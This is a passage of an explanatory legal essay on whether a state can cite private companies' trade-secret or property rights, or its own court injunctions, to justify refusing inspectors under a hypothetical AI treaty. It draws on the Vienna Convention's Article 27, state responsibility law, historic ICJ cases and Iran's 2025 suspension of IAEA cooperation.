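# Whether a state can cite private companies' rights to excuse refusing inspectors under an AI agreement

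## What is being claimed when a state cites a company's rights to inspectors?

Some treaties let outside inspectors enter a country to check whether its government is complying. Inspectors have worked at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works, some of them owned by private companies. Occasionally, a state that has agreed to inspection turns inspectors away, citing a company's trade secrets, property or privacy. The question is then whether that reason is valid under international law or the state has broken the treaty. This problem is likely to be acute for artificial intelligence, because companies own most of what an inspector would want to see. Here, *AI agreement* means any binding treaty between states that limits or monitors AI development and lets outsiders check compliance.

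Suppose that an AI agreement is in force for State A. It requires each party to give an international inspectorate access to any large data centre within 72 hours of a request. Company F runs such a data centre in A. When the inspectorate asks to see it, F refuses, saying that its training code (the software that turns data and computing power into a finished model) is a trade secret. F then wins an injunction from a court in A forbidding A's officials to bring the inspectors in. After the 72 hours run out, A's foreign ministry writes to the inspectorate that the injunction prevents it from giving access.

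When state A refuses inspectors by citing a company's rights, it may be making any of four claims: that its law forbids the visit; that the treaty, properly read, does not require the visit; that the company refused and the state did not; or that the state was unable to provide access. Each claim falls under a different rule of international law, and a fact that helps A with one can hurt it with another.

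### Breach, attribution and excuse

A treaty binds the states that join it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention), which sets out how treaties work, requires parties to perform a treaty in force "in good faith". F is not a party to the AI agreement, so it breaks no treaty by refusing inspectors unless the agreement gives companies duties of their own, which would be unusual. The access duty, the obligation to let inspectors see places, records or systems, falls on A. To meet it, A has to use its internal law, meaning its constitution, statutes, regulations and court orders, to make F give access. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because A owes access that F controls.

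A second body of rules governs what happens when a state breaches an international obligation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law that binds every state, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or failure to act that is attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

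A state breaches an obligation when it does less than it owed, so whether there is a breach depends on the kind of obligation. An unqualified promise of access within 72 hours is an obligation of result. If no inspector is inside when the deadline passes, state A has breached it, however hard it tried. A promise to take all reasonable steps to secure access is an obligation of conduct, which A meets by making the required effort, even if inspectors never get in. The clause in the worked case reads like an obligation of result, though a real treaty might well mix the two.

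Under the rules of attribution, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, though a private company's ordinarily does not. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility expressly includes organs with judicial functions. As far as the inspectorate is concerned, the judge who granted F's injunction therefore acted for A, even if A's government sent lawyers to oppose it.

A state needs an excuse only when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation. The Articles call such an excuse a "circumstance precluding wrongfulness" and recognise six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A state that proves one of them has committed no wrong for as long as the circumstance lasts. The obligation survives, however, so A would have to admit the inspectors once the obstacle had gone. The Articles leave open whether A would owe compensation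 for losses in the meantime. A state that shows it never had the obligation is in a far better position, because it owes nothing.

### Four claims in one reply

The most natural reading of A's letter is that A's own law forbids the visit. This is probably the weakest argument in the letter. In making it, A concedes that the treaty required the visit and that the visit did not happen, and offers the injunction as justification. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and internal law includes injunctions as well as statutes.

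A state that says "the treaty does not require it" is denying that it breached the treaty. The dispute is then about what the text means. Does "access to a data centre" include the code running on the machines inside, or only the building and the equipment? Does another clause let a party protect commercial secrets? Must the inspectorate first accept managed access, which is inspection under negotiated limits that protect unrelated secrets while still answering the compliance question? Under the Vienna Convention, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. F's secrecy claim, that trade-secret rights entitle it to withhold the code, helps A here only as far as the treaty allows for it. If the treaty does allow F to withhold the code, there is no breach.

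When A says "the company refused, not us", it is denying attribution. A has a point, since F's refusal is F's own act. The inspectorate can answer that it is complaining about A's own failure to get the inspectors in. The strength of that answer depends on the obligation. If A has an obligation of result, it makes no difference who refused the inspectors. If A has an obligation of conduct, the question is whether it exercised due diligence, the standard of effort by which lawyers judge a state's control of private actors, and A can try to show that it did enough. A's position is more awkward in the worked case because its own court took F's side.

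Finally, if A says "we could not do it", it accepts that it had a duty and failed to meet it, but claims an excuse. The closest legal ground is force majeure, which requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A court order that a higher court could overturn does not seem to meet that test. A would have a better argument if an earthquake had destroyed the data centre the night before the inspection.

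A can make all four arguments in the alternative, as litigants usually do, but they are hard to reconcile. If A insists that its law left it no choice, it partly concedes that the treaty required something different. Blaming the company still leaves A to explain its own judge's role in the refusal.

Small changes to the facts can change which claim is central. If F had locked its doors and never gone to court, A would have no court order to cite, and the argument would be about how hard A had tried to get the inspectors in. If A's officials had cited a trade-secrets statute before F had even objected, nobody could say that F was the one refusing. If the AI agreement had an annex that exempted source code, A might not need an excuse, as long as it let the inspectors see everything else.

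### What inspectors would want to see

The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the treaty limits. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026, gives the example of a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a new model. The total used is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in actual use, and the running time in seconds. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

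An inspector could estimate most of those quantities without reading F's code, by counting the chips, looking up their speed and checking the electricity records. It is harder to tell what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and only the training would count towards the cap. The Lowy Institute points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help to tell training from other computing. If those patterns left doubt, inspectors would probably ask for the computing records, which show what jobs ran on which machines and when, and then for the training code. They would ask last for the model weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that makes the model work. In the worked case, F objects to exposing its code, so much of what the inspectorate wants may fall outside that objection.

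A treaty that limited what models can do would require more intrusive inspections than one that limited how much computing goes into them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare AI with chemical weapons in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis of past inspection regimes published by Uppsala University. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of processors can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors can test for sarin as a substance, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without running or studying the model.

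Companies hold this material because they made it. They build or rent the data centres, employ the engineers and pay for the training. Much of the material's value depends on secrecy, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and the code would show a competitor how F works. Companies have reason to fear inspectors. The Lowy Institute warns that a verifier with its own frontier laboratories could use an inspection to spy on rivals' methods.

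How strong that fear is will depend on who the inspectors are. Using a database of 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time. If a bilateral agreement between the United States and China followed this pattern, Chinese officials would inspect American companies' data centres, and American officials would inspect Chinese ones. Domestic audiences would be most sympathetic to a secrecy claim under that arrangement.

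Private ownership has not made inspection unworkable in the past. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules. The comparison is limited because the inspectors at Votkinsk watched the trucks leaving the gate and did not have to read the factory's design files. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent of those files may be the evidence inspectors need.

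Outsiders who examine advanced models today may depend on the company's agreement. In Australia, according to the Lowy Institute, a memorandum of understanding commits the developer Anthropic to joint safety evaluations with the national AI Safety Institute, an advisory body with no AI-specific regulation behind it. An access duty like the one A has accepted would replace such an arrangement with an obligation that A owes to other states, whether or not F agrees.

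### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

No AI agreement in this sense exists yet. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes it as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It relies on national oversight bodies and on reports to a conference of the parties, and it gives no international team the right to enter a data centre. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, published at the time of the first signatures, reported the complaint that the convention lacked enforcement mechanisms.

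The convention also does not appear to be in force. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026.

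Although it is the one binding text, the convention also leaves each party largely free to choose how to deal with private companies. A party can apply the convention's main obligations to them or address the risks from their activities by other appropriate measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, Ukraine has opted for other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act.

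The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have talked about AI repeatedly in 2026 without coming close to agreeing to inspections. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he said that AI development must stay "always under human control", while Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced a plan for a channel to handle AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI scheduled for November (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree*).

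The two presidents still disagreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi again wanted the technology kept under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. But both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither government had explained how this would work.

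Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Drafts of a treaty with real inspection rights are circulating, but no actual government is in State A's position. For now, anyone judging a reply like State A's has to rely on the general law of treaties and state responsibility, and on what states have done under older inspection treaties.

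## Can a state rely on its own law to justify breaking a treaty?

State A told the inspectorate that an injunction prevented it from opening Company F's data centre. That defence fails between states, because a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by pointing to its own law. The one stated exception concerns how the state came to join the treaty. However, the rule does not determine what the treaty required.

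### What Article 27 rules out

Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification for ...". This rule does not affect Article 46, which deals with consent that a government gave in violation of its own rules on making treaties.

To "invoke" a law here means to rely on it as the answer to another state's complaint. A may tell the inspectorate about the injunction and ask it to wait three weeks for an appeal, and the inspectorate may agree. But A may not treat the injunction as a final answer to the complaint. The article restrains only parties to the treaty, so F can still rely on trade-secret law in A's courts.

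The "provisions of its internal law" can come from any level of government. In its 2001 commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission rejected the term "national law" because in some legal systems it covers only the central legislature's laws. The Commission wanted a term that covers the laws and regulations of every authority at every level. The French equivalent of "internal law", *droit interne*, also covers unwritten rules and judicial decisions.

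The word "its" in Article 27 leaves a small gap. If F's parent company has its seat in State B, A might cite B's secrecy law instead of its own. Article 27 does not literally cover that argument, but A would gain little from it, because the law of state responsibility does not recognise a foreign statute as an excuse.

A "justification" is a reason that would make a state's failure to perform a treaty lawful. Article 27 bars states from using internal law as such a reason, but it does not affect excuses under international law, such as force majeure.

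Article 27 applies only to a "failure to perform" a treaty, so somebody must first establish what the treaty required and that the party did not do it. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, applied this logic in 2008 in a dispute between Djibouti and France. Djibouti had requested a French criminal file under a treaty on mutual legal assistance, and a French investigating judge had refused to release it. Djibouti argued that France could not rely on its internal law to justify the refusal. The Court accepted the general rule but held that it did not help Djibouti, because the treaty required each party to handle requests in the manner its own law provided. France was therefore citing its law in order to apply the treaty. France lost only on a narrower point, its failure to give Djibouti proper reasons.

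If the AI agreement had promised access "in accordance with the law of the inspected party", A's injunction would be relevant to what A owed. The International Law Commission explains that in such cases the international rule itself makes internal law relevant, either as a fact or as part of the standard. The clause A accepted contains no such wording.

### From the Kiel Canal to the Vienna conference

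The rule is much older than the Vienna Convention. Its leading statements come from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, which sat between the two world wars. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, collects them, starting with the Permanent Court's first judgment, in the 1923 case of the steamship *Wimbledon*. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open, but it turned the ship away, citing its own neutrality orders. The Permanent Court held that those orders could not prevail over the treaty. This is probably the old case closest to a refused inspection, because Germany cited its own regulations to deny access it had promised.

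Later cases made the principle general. The *Greco-Bulgarian Communities* opinion of 1930 concerned the property of minority communities whose members had emigrated. The Court said that, between the parties to a treaty, internal law cannot prevail over the treaty. In the *Free Zones* case, France wanted to move its customs line up to the Swiss border despite old treaty commitments around Geneva. The Court found it "certain" that France could not use its own legislation "to limit the scope of her international obligations".

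The third case, from 1932, concerned Polish nationals in the Free City of Danzig and showed that the principle also limits the complaining side. Poland wanted to rely on Danzig's constitution, but the Court answered that Poland could hold Danzig only to its international obligations, just as a state could not cite its own constitution to evade such obligations. Similarly, if an inspectorate complains that A's officials ignored A's own inspection statute, the complaint may be true without proving a breach of the AI agreement.

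The International Law Commission left the rule out of its 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention because it thought the rule belonged to the law of state responsibility. At the Vienna conference in April 1968, Pakistan's delegate complained that states sometimes invoked their internal laws to evade international obligations, and proposed an amendment to stop any party from using "its constitution or its laws as an excuse". The wording closely followed a declaration the Commission had drafted in 1949. The amendment passed by 55 votes to none, with 30 abstentions, according to the record of the United Nations' *29th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968).

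The abstentions seem to reflect doubt about where to put the principle more than opposition to it. The United States accepted the principle but preferred to see it in a convention on state responsibility. France did not object to it but questioned whether the addition was necessary. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the conference's expert consultant, called the principle generally recognised. Chile's delegate defended it by arguing that a state can always cite its constitution as a reason not to sign a treaty, but once it has consented, neither its constitution nor its ordinary legislation can justify evading the treaty's obligations.

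A drafting committee then gave the rule its own article and replaced "constitution" and "laws" with "internal law", to match the draft of what became Article 46. The record of the United Nations' *72nd meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) includes two reservations about the new article. Venezuela's delegate rejected the rule, saying that his country could not recognise any obligation as superior to its constitutional law, and cited a 1965 ruling of its Supreme Court. Argentina's delegate pointed out that some treaties contain constitutional reservations, which a party could invoke to the extent they allowed. This second point is compatible with the rule, because a party that uses an exception written into the treaty has not failed to perform it.

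In 1988 the International Court of Justice applied the principle that international law prevails over domestic law to a dispute between the United States and the United Nations. Congress had passed a law in 1987 against offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the Attorney General concluded that it required him to close the organisation's observer mission to the UN in New York. The UN said that closing the mission would violate the agreement under which the United States hosts its headquarters, and asked for arbitration. The United States replied that arbitration would not be appropriate while the matter was before its own courts. In an advisory opinion that April, the Court held unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate, and traced the principle to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. The dispute ended after a federal judge in New York read the 1987 law as not applying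 to the mission and the government did not appeal.

The Articles on State Responsibility restate the rule twice. Under Article 3, international law alone decides whether an act is internationally wrongful, even if internal law treats the act as lawful or compelled the state to do it, as A says its injunction did. Article 3 also covers obligations that do not come from treaties. The International Law Commission considered modelling it on Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but thought that a ban on invoking internal law sounded like a rule of procedure, and it wanted to state the underlying principle.

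Article 32 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) applies the same rule after a state has committed a wrong. The state must stop the wrong and make reparation, and it cannot cite its internal law to excuse failing to do so. States have changed their laws to meet such duties. After Japan protested in 1906 against California's discriminatory schooling policies, California revised its legislation. Germany provided for an amendment to the Weimar Constitution to satisfy the Treaty of Versailles.

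### Why the rule binds the United States as well as China

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. China joined in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, and France and India are also not parties. Article 27 would therefore not apply as a treaty rule to an AI agreement between the United States and China.

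The same rule would still bind both countries as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Article 27 has a strong claim to be a codification of established custom. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, from the treaty database LegaCarta, describes the whole convention that way, although some of its articles were new in 1969. The Permanent Court was applying the principle decades before the Vienna conference, and governments had agreed to it, expressly or implicitly, when the League of Nations consulted them before a codification conference in 1930. The International Court applied it to the United States in its 1988 opinion, and described Article 27 as reflecting custom in the Djibouti case, where the respondent, France, was also not a party to the convention. The United States would therefore have great difficulty arguing that it can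 plead its own law because it never joined the convention.

### Statutes, property rights, contracts and injunctions

A company's objection to inspectors can take several legal forms. A trade-secrets statute is the easiest to classify because it is plainly internal law. A state cannot rely on an old law that it forgot to amend, or on one that its legislature passed after the state joined the treaty, such as Iran's 2025 law suspending cooperation with nuclear inspectors.

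Constitutional property rights are still internal law, even though they carry more weight domestically and governments tend to cite them with more confidence. The Danzig opinion dealt with a constitution, and Pakistan's amendment named constitutions first. Constitutional limits on searches, such as those in the United States, are also internal law.

Confidentiality contracts are a less obvious case, because no legislature wrote them. Suppose that F rents computing power to a customer and has promised not to reveal what the customer runs. That promise is binding only under some country's law. The Permanent Court held in the *Serbian Loans* case (1929) that this is true of any contract that is not between states acting as states. If A tells the inspectorate that F would be liable to its customer for opening the records, A is citing its own contract law. A could change that law, for instance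 by shielding companies from liability when they comply with an inspection. A secrecy agreement between A's own officials and F would not help A either, because two parties cannot contract away what one of them owes to a third. The analysis changes where an investment treaty protects the company, because that right comes from international law.

A cannot use the injunction to justify a breach, even though its government did not ask for it and may not be allowed to defy it. Governments in this position often cite the independence of their judges, but the Commission counts judicial decisions as internal law, and the judge acts for A. The same applies to lower levels of government, so if F's data centre were in a province with its own privacy law, A would be responsible for that law too.

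### LaGrand, Avena and Medellín

The best-documented example of domestic law preventing a state from meeting a treaty obligation comes from the United States. It concerns prisoners, but A faces the same kind of conflict. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a separate treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, police must tell foreigners they arrest about their right to contact a consulate. Arizona did not tell Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers whom it convicted of murder and sentenced to death. When they later raised the point, American courts refused to consider it because the brothers had not raised it earlier, under a rule known as procedural default.

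Arizona executed Karl LaGrand in February 1999 and was due to execute his brother Walter on 3 March. Germany went to the International Court of Justice on 2 March, and the Court ordered the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case was pending. The federal government passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and Arizona executed Walter on the evening of 3 March.

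In its 2001 judgment the Court held that the United States had breached the consular convention, partly because procedural default had kept American courts from giving effect to the brothers' rights. It also held that its order had been binding and that the United States had breached it. The Court acknowledged that the order had not required the United States to exercise powers it did not have, but found that passing on the text without comment fell well short of all available measures. An access clause that required a party to take only "all measures at its disposal" would likewise leave some room to argue about the limits of the government's powers. A's clause requires a result, so A cannot make that argument.

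Mexico brought a similar case, *Avena*, for its nationals on death row. In 2004 the Court found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights and ordered it to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences by whatever means it chose. One of them was José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had convicted. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three.

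The Supreme Court held that the *Avena* judgment bound the United States under international law but was not automatically enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Congress could have done so by statute but did not. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, despite a further order from the International Court. In January 2009 the International Court found the United States in breach again and said that obstacles in domestic law did not relieve it of its obligation.

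The two courts' rulings are consistent because they answered different questions. Even so, Medellín was executed, and Mexico had no way to compel a Texas state court to comply. Article 27 and the equivalent customary rule determine which state is in the wrong, but they will not get an inspector into F's premises if the AI agreement has no force in A's courts.

### The constitutional objection

Constitutional lawyers object that a government has only the powers its constitution gives it and cannot enlarge them by making a promise to foreigners. If it could, a foreign ministry might sign away property rights or protection from searches that parliament could not remove by ordinary law. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court refused to let the military try civilian wives of American servicemen abroad without a jury, although international agreements had assigned the cases to American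 military courts. According to the leading opinion, no agreement with a foreign nation could free the government from the Constitution's limits. Venezuela's delegate took much the same position in Vienna.

The objection may well be right about what A's judges should do. The usual reply is that it concerns the treaty's validity inside A, while other states are complaining about A's obligations to them. National courts often make this distinction themselves. Binder and Brölmann (2018), in *The Law of Treaties*, quote a Polish ruling of 2003 that a treaty's binding effect between states is "not identical with" its effect in the domestic legal order. The court refused to apply an unpromulgated agreement domestically but did not deny that it could operate between the states. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2015, when it allowed parliament to pass a statute contradicting a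 tax treaty while recognising that this could breach international law.

In the worked case, a judge in A could hold that opening F's code to inspectors violates the constitution, and A would still be answerable to the inspectorate for missing the deadline. This is harsh on a government with conflicting duties, but excusing A would be worse for its treaty partners, who had no say in A's constitution and let inspectors into their own data centres relying on A's promise.

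A can also avoid this harshness by checking its constitution before it joins. The Italian jurist Roberto Ago said states sometimes hesitate to take on treaties for this reason, in a debate recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1436th meeting* (1977). He said the United States was slow to ratify some labour conventions because its constituent states controlled labour law and the federal government might be unable to carry them out.

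### The exception for defective consent

Article 46 lets a state rely on its internal law in one situation, to argue that it never validly consented to the treaty. Its consent must have violated a provision of its internal law "regarding competence to conclude treaties", and that provision must be of fundamental importance. The violation must also have been manifest, meaning "objectively evident to any State" acting normally and in good faith. As the Soviet jurist Nikolai Ushakov told the International Law Commission in 1977, Article 27 concerns the performance of a valid treaty, whereas Article 46 concerns the state's competence to conclude one.

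The drafters disagreed about how far a state's own law should affect the validity of its consent to a treaty. In 1951 the International Law Commission favoured making consent depend on each state's constitution. By 1966, when it produced the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries*, it had reversed itself. It reasoned that no government can be expected to monitor how every other government handles a treaty internally, and that ratification exists partly to give each state time to check its own requirements. It found several cases in which a state had called a treaty invalid on constitutional grounds, but none in which the other side had accepted the claim. In most of the diplomatic incidents, it added, the state wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons.

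The International Court took a similarly strict view in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002). The two countries' heads of state had signed a declaration on their maritime boundary in 1975. Nigeria later argued that the declaration did not bind it because its Supreme Military Council had never given the approval that the constitution required. The Court agreed that rules on who may sign treaties are of fundamental importance, but held that Nigeria was still bound. It reasoned that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that states have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries.

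F's trade-secret rights do not meet the first condition, because they do not concern who may conclude treaties for A. The Commission distinguished limits on a government's power to enter into a treaty from limits on its power to carry one out, and a company's right to refuse inspectors is a limit of the second kind.

A would have a better plea in the unusual case where its constitution requires parliament to approve any treaty "affecting private property" and the president ratified the AI agreement alone. That requirement is a rule about competence to make treaties, and probably a fundamental one. But other states could reasonably have thought that a treaty on inspecting computers did not affect property in the relevant sense. The Commission gave a similar example, a requirement that parliament approve "political" treaties, to show how open to interpretation such clauses can be. A would have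 a real chance only if the rule were widely known and plainly covered inspections.

A might also lose the argument through its own conduct. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that learns of a defect in its consent and then behaves as though the treaty were valid can lose the right to challenge it. A year of routine inspections at other companies' sites would probably be enough. Even if A succeeded, it could lose its own right to inspect others along with its duty to admit inspectors to F, because it would be arguing that its consent to the treaty was invalid.

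### Reservations that invoke internal law

A state that foresees the conflict can try to limit its obligations by making a reservation, which is a unilateral statement, made on signing or ratifying, that excludes or changes the effect of some treaty provisions for that state. A valid reservation reduces what the state owes, so Article 27 applies to narrower obligations.

Reservations that refer to internal law in general terms tend to attract objections. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it attached a reservation that nothing in the treaty required or authorised action prohibited by the US Constitution as the United States interprets it. Several states objected, including the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Finland has objected to several reservations that subject the Convention on the Rights of the Child to national law or religious principles, arguing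 that other parties cannot tell what the reserving state has accepted, and that a party may not cite internal law to excuse non-performance. Costa Rica and Guatemala entered reservations to Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties itself, reading it as covering ordinary legislation but not their constitutions. The United Kingdom objected to those as well.

A reservation can still have effect after another state objects to it. Under the Vienna Convention, the treaty may still be in force between the two states, except for the provisions the reservation concerns, to the extent of the reservation. A reservation must also meet a stricter test, compatibility with the treaty's object and purpose. If A had joined the AI agreement "subject to its laws on trade secrets", other parties could argue that this made the inspection clause meaningless, since A could pass any secrecy law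 it liked. A reservation limited to source code, with a promise to supply other evidence instead, would be easier to defend.

The agreement might also forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. A reservation is of little use in a treaty between only two states, because it amounts to a proposal to renegotiate, which the other side can refuse. In any case, a state must make a reservation before it is bound. State A made none when it joined, and it cannot add one in the letter it sends after the 72 hours expire.

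## What happened when Iran and Kenya cited domestic law?

Iran and Kenya have made roughly the argument in State A's letter. In 2025 Iran closed its nuclear sites to international inspectors under a law its parliament had just passed. A decade earlier, Kenya withheld its president's financial records from an international criminal court, saying Kenyan law protected them. Both lost the legal argument, but the inspectors have still not entered Iran's bombed sites, and the court's case collapsed without the records.

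### Iran's law of 2 July 2025

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Iran's agreement, in force since 1974, requires the country to report its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the reports.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

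The IAEA halted inspections when the attacks began, and Iran agreed. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the director general's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). Iran therefore did not cause the interruption, but its new law prolonged it.

Iran's parliament passed the law on 25 June, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. In RFE/RL's translation (2025), the law obliged the government to "suspend all cooperation" with the IAEA under the NPT and its safeguards. *Iranian Parliament moves to suspend cooperation with IAEA*, in the state-run Iran Daily (2025), reports that the ban covered inspectors,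 cameras and reports. It would last until the Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were safe and that other states respected Iran's right to enrich uranium. Anyone who broke the law risked six months to two years in prison, a heavy fine, or 31 to 74 lashes.

An Iranian official who admitted inspectors without the council's approval would thus have committed a crime. State A's officials are in a similar position, since they would defy a court by bringing inspectors into Company F's data centre. The resemblance is limited because Iran's legislature wrote a public law specifically to stop inspections, and no company was asserting trade secrets or property rights. The case tests whether a state can use its own statute as an excuse, but it does not show how an inspectorate would treat a genuine secrecy claim.

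Iran also had arguments from international law. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for a parliamentary committee, cited Article 10 of the NPT and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, Iran International reported. Article 10 lets a state withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Iran did not withdraw. Article 60 lets a party suspend a treaty in response to another party's material breach. It is hard to apply to the safeguards agreement, because the other party to that agreement is the agency, which did not carry out the bombing.

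*The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran* (Kwong, 2025) reports that Iranian officials also said the law did not violate the safeguards agreement because it only suspended it. Unless the treaty or general international law gives a right to suspend, however, suspending an inspection duty just means not performing it. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the officials' position harder to defend on 3 July by affirming that Iran remained committed to both the NPT and the safeguards agreement, according to Reuters' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

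### The agency's reply and the Cairo agreement

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected Iran's argument before its president had signed the law. In an American television interview in late June, he said that the treaty took precedence and that a state could not cite domestic law to avoid its obligations, according to Iran International's *Tehran could resume enriching uranium in a matter of months, Grossi says*. This is essentially the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, so the rule binds Iran as customary law.

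In August Iran proposed what it called a new arrangement. The agency would request each inspection of an undamaged site "case by case". For the damaged sites, Iran would submit a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate cooperation. Grossi answered on 15 August that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He offered to discuss how inspectors would reach the bombed facilities and to take Iran's security concerns into account, provided the agreement's rights and obligations did not change.

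Grossi (2025) put the legal point differently on 8 September, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said that national law may create obligations domestically, but "it cannot do so for the IAEA". The EU (2025) endorsed that position two days later. It goes slightly further than Article 27, because Grossi was also saying that the agency did not have to follow the Iranian law, for example by asking Iran's security council for permission to exercise a right it already had. An AI inspectorate could similarly decline to argue its case before the judge who granted F's injunction, and A's government would have to do so instead.

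On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Its text is not public, but Grossi described it the next day as a way to reconcile Iran's new law with its existing treaty obligations. According to his statement (IAEA, 2025), the agreement covered every facility, including the bombed ones. Iran would follow its new internal procedures before granting access, but the safeguards agreement did not change. This seems a sensible way to treat domestic law, because the agency let Iran decide which body approved a visit as long as the approval came.

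The Cairo agreement partly worked for a few weeks. In October and November the agency carried out ten inspections or checks of design information at seven of the 13 undamaged facilities, but none at the damaged ones. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution pressing Iran for information on its enriched uranium. Iran told the agency the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated. According to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025), the resolution prompted the termination. Legally, the termination removed the agreed procedures but not Iran's underlying duty to admit inspectors.

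### The argument moves from law to bombs

Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites even after it ended the Cairo agreement. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency had visited every undamaged facility at least once between the June attacks and late February 2026, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. The suspension law was still in force, but it had always allowed the security council to approve visits, so Iran could not credibly say that the law left it no choice.

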